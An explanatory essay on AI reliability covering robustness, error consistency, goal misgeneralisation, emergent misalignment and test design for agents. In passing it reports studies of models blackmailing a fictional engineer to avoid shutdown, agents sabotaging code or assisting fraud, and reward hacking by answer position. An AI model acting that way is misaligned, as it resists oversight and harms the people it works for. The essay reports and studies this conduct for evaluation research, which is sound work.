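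*Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness* means performing just as well when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as different wording or a rearranged picture. *Reach* is how hard or unfamiliar a problem can be before the model stops solving it. To settle an open problem in mathematics, a model needs only one correct proof, even if 999 other attempts fail. A model that pays a company's invoices has to be right nearly every time, including when a supplier redesigns its invoice. Bhatia's 15-puzzle model had reach without robustness, since it solved almost every well-scrambled board but failed on a board one move from solved.

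### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026 to measure how consistently models answer easy questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four. According to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026), each family has an original question and three versions that change the wording, objects or layout.

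The strictest score counts a family only if the model answers all four questions correctly on every attempt. With four attempts at each question, that makes 16 answers. If a model got each answer right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass

0.97^16 ≈ 61%

of the families.

The best five of the 18 models did better than this. They got 96–98% of single attempts right and passed 85.8% of families on average, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Their errors must therefore cluster in certain families. At 97% accuracy, 100 families would produce about 48 wrong answers, or three or four per family if they all fall in 14 families. All five models scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they had the necessary abilities but didn't always apply them successfully. Another model scored at least 98.5% by this lenient measure but only 18.6% by the strict one.

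Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% involved position, direction or a path through an image, and 23% involved miscounting. Visual errors were this common partly because 58% of the questions include a picture, but extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text.

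The exam probably overstates how often models fail ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also didn't show that the questions are outside the training distribution, and a new picture of coffee mugs may be well inside it. The results show that models can be unreliable even on tasks that may be familiar, but not how much worse models get as tasks become less familiar.

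### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model can fail by making the same mistake every time or by making different mistakes on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, separated these with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. Model A always answers 12, so its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. Model B answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Its average answer is right, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1, even though both models have the same average squared error of 4. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

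Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question or task. Errors were more inconsistent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Since harder questions usually take more reasoning, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median length. The longer attempts had more inconsistent errors, although their accuracy was about the same.

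A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So a long attempt may be partly a sign that the model is struggling, rather than the cause of its inconsistency.

Averaging several answers also reduced error. In a test with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, averaging four answers lowers the variance to 1 and the total error from 5 to 2. Averaging is harder for an agent whose actions can't be undone, such as one that sends payments, because it can't try several actions and then combine them.

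The effect of model size on the consistency of errors is unclear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but about as consistent or slightly less so on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error), so variance made up a greater share of the remaining error.

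Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, although variance has halved. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that a model with almost no error of either kind could still count as highly incoherent. He also argues that in most of the paper's experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger.

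Replying to RobertM's post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another defended the result about length as extremely robust, but claimed only that larger models are not consistently more coherent. RobertM's main objections don't affect the result about length.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the experiment. Longer arguments can make several answers to a question look plausible, when a short one may support only one. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. This is a good reason to doubt that the experiment reveals how models work. It matters less to someone using a model, who has to deal with the varied answers either way.

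Hägele and colleagues take their results to suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is weaker, because they used models from summer 2025 and needed tasks with a clear right answer. Most of those tasks also weren't designed to distinguish the intended goal from a similar one that would have earned the same reward in training.

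### Able to act, but with the wrong aim

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a model's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended aim doesn't. The classic example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

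The reward was correct throughout training, since the agents earned it only for reaching the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same actions on every training level, so an agent pursuing either goal would have earned the same reward.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment designed to produce this failure in a language model. The right answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to choose by position.

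The same problem can affect honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model trained on correct labels from a human engineer. The model could learn to give the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Either would fit the training data perfectly, but the two would produce different labels for a program written to fool the engineer.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

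Trained behaviour doesn't always carry over to new situations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a case where researchers tried to correct a misbehaving model with standard training on human feedback. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not when it acted as an agent. A chat test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave once it has tools and can act for itself.

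In 2025, researchers found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as agents. These are case studies, so they show that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly in other situations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers raised the score to 79.4% by adjusting the fine-tuned model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. They had found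 that direction in the model before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning evidently hadn't erased it.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that when fine-tuning makes a model misbehave, the misbehaviour spreads less to prompts that are more distant from the fine-tuning prompts. This held in all 12 settings tested. The study measured distance before fine-tuning, by comparing the model's internal activity on a new prompt with its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. Good behaviour might fade with distance in the same way, though it could also spread differently.

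In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to reward beneficial traits in OpenAI models. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas that the training didn't cover, and the improvement persisted when testers tried to undermine it. This is good evidence that intended behaviour can generalise beyond the training examples, but the benchmarks can't cover every situation in which people will use a model.

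What a model learned earlier can also affect how it generalises from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were supposed to follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. The examples alone were evidently consistent with more than one set of values, much as the CoinRun levels were consistent with more than one aim the agent could learn.

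### Why greater ability doesn't correct the aim

Making a CoinRun agent better at jumping helps it reach the end of more levels, but doesn't make it more likely to get the coin. Similarly, training a language model to complete longer or less familiar tasks doesn't make it more likely to pursue the intended aim, unless the extra training also rewards that aim in cases where other aims would lead to different actions.

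Suppose an agent has the intended aim in 90% of unfamiliar situations and achieves its aim half the time, whether or not that aim is the intended one. It then achieves a wrong aim in 5% of these situations. If training makes it always succeed, this rises to 10%, even though its aims are no worse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier research that more robust abilities could worsen outcomes in this way.

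A model can also notice mistakes caused by a lack of ability more easily than a wrong aim, because error messages and failed tests can reveal those mistakes. An agent with the wrong aim can carry out its plan perfectly and get no such signal.

One remedy is to train on situations where the possible aims require different actions. If only one CoinRun level in 1,000 has the coin somewhere other than the end, an agent that always runs to the end can still succeed on 99.9% of levels, so training on the average score does little to change its behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* instead recommends training that minimises the worst expected shortfall from the best possible score. The rare level then has a large effect on training because the agent does badly on it. But someone has to include such levels in the training data, which is hard when nobody has anticipated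 the situation.

### Testing length and distance separately

A high average score on familiar tasks is weak evidence about how a model will do on a long or unusual one. Testers therefore have to vary length and distance separately. Suppose a clinic wants a model to book appointments, and the model handles 99% of ordinary requests and 70% of a certain unusual kind. If errors are independent and any mistake counts as a failure, the geometric model predicts these results:

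| Requests in one session | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 ordinary | 99% |
| 1 unusual | 70% |
| 50 ordinary | about 60% |
| 49 ordinary and 1 unusual | about 43% |

The clinic should then measure all four. If the model completes far fewer than 60% of sessions with 50 ordinary requests, the length of the session is probably causing errors, perhaps because the model loses track of earlier bookings. If it completes about 60% of those but falls well short of 43% on the mixed sessions, it probably has extra trouble handling an unusual request in the middle of a long session. An average over single requests, nearly all of them ordinary, would be close to 99% and wouldn't reveal either problem.

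Each test also needs many trials. A model that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 successes in a row. They should spread these trials over many versions of the task, because errors cluster in particular versions and 300 successes on one may be little evidence of success on another.

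Running more tests won't reveal that a model has learned the wrong goal if every test resembles its training. A CoinRun agent could pass 300 levels with the coin at the right-hand end and still ignore the coin on the first level where it is somewhere else. To test honesty, researchers need cases where the true answer is unwelcome, or where the person checking wouldn't notice a false one. They should also give the model the same tools and freedom to act that it will have when deployed.
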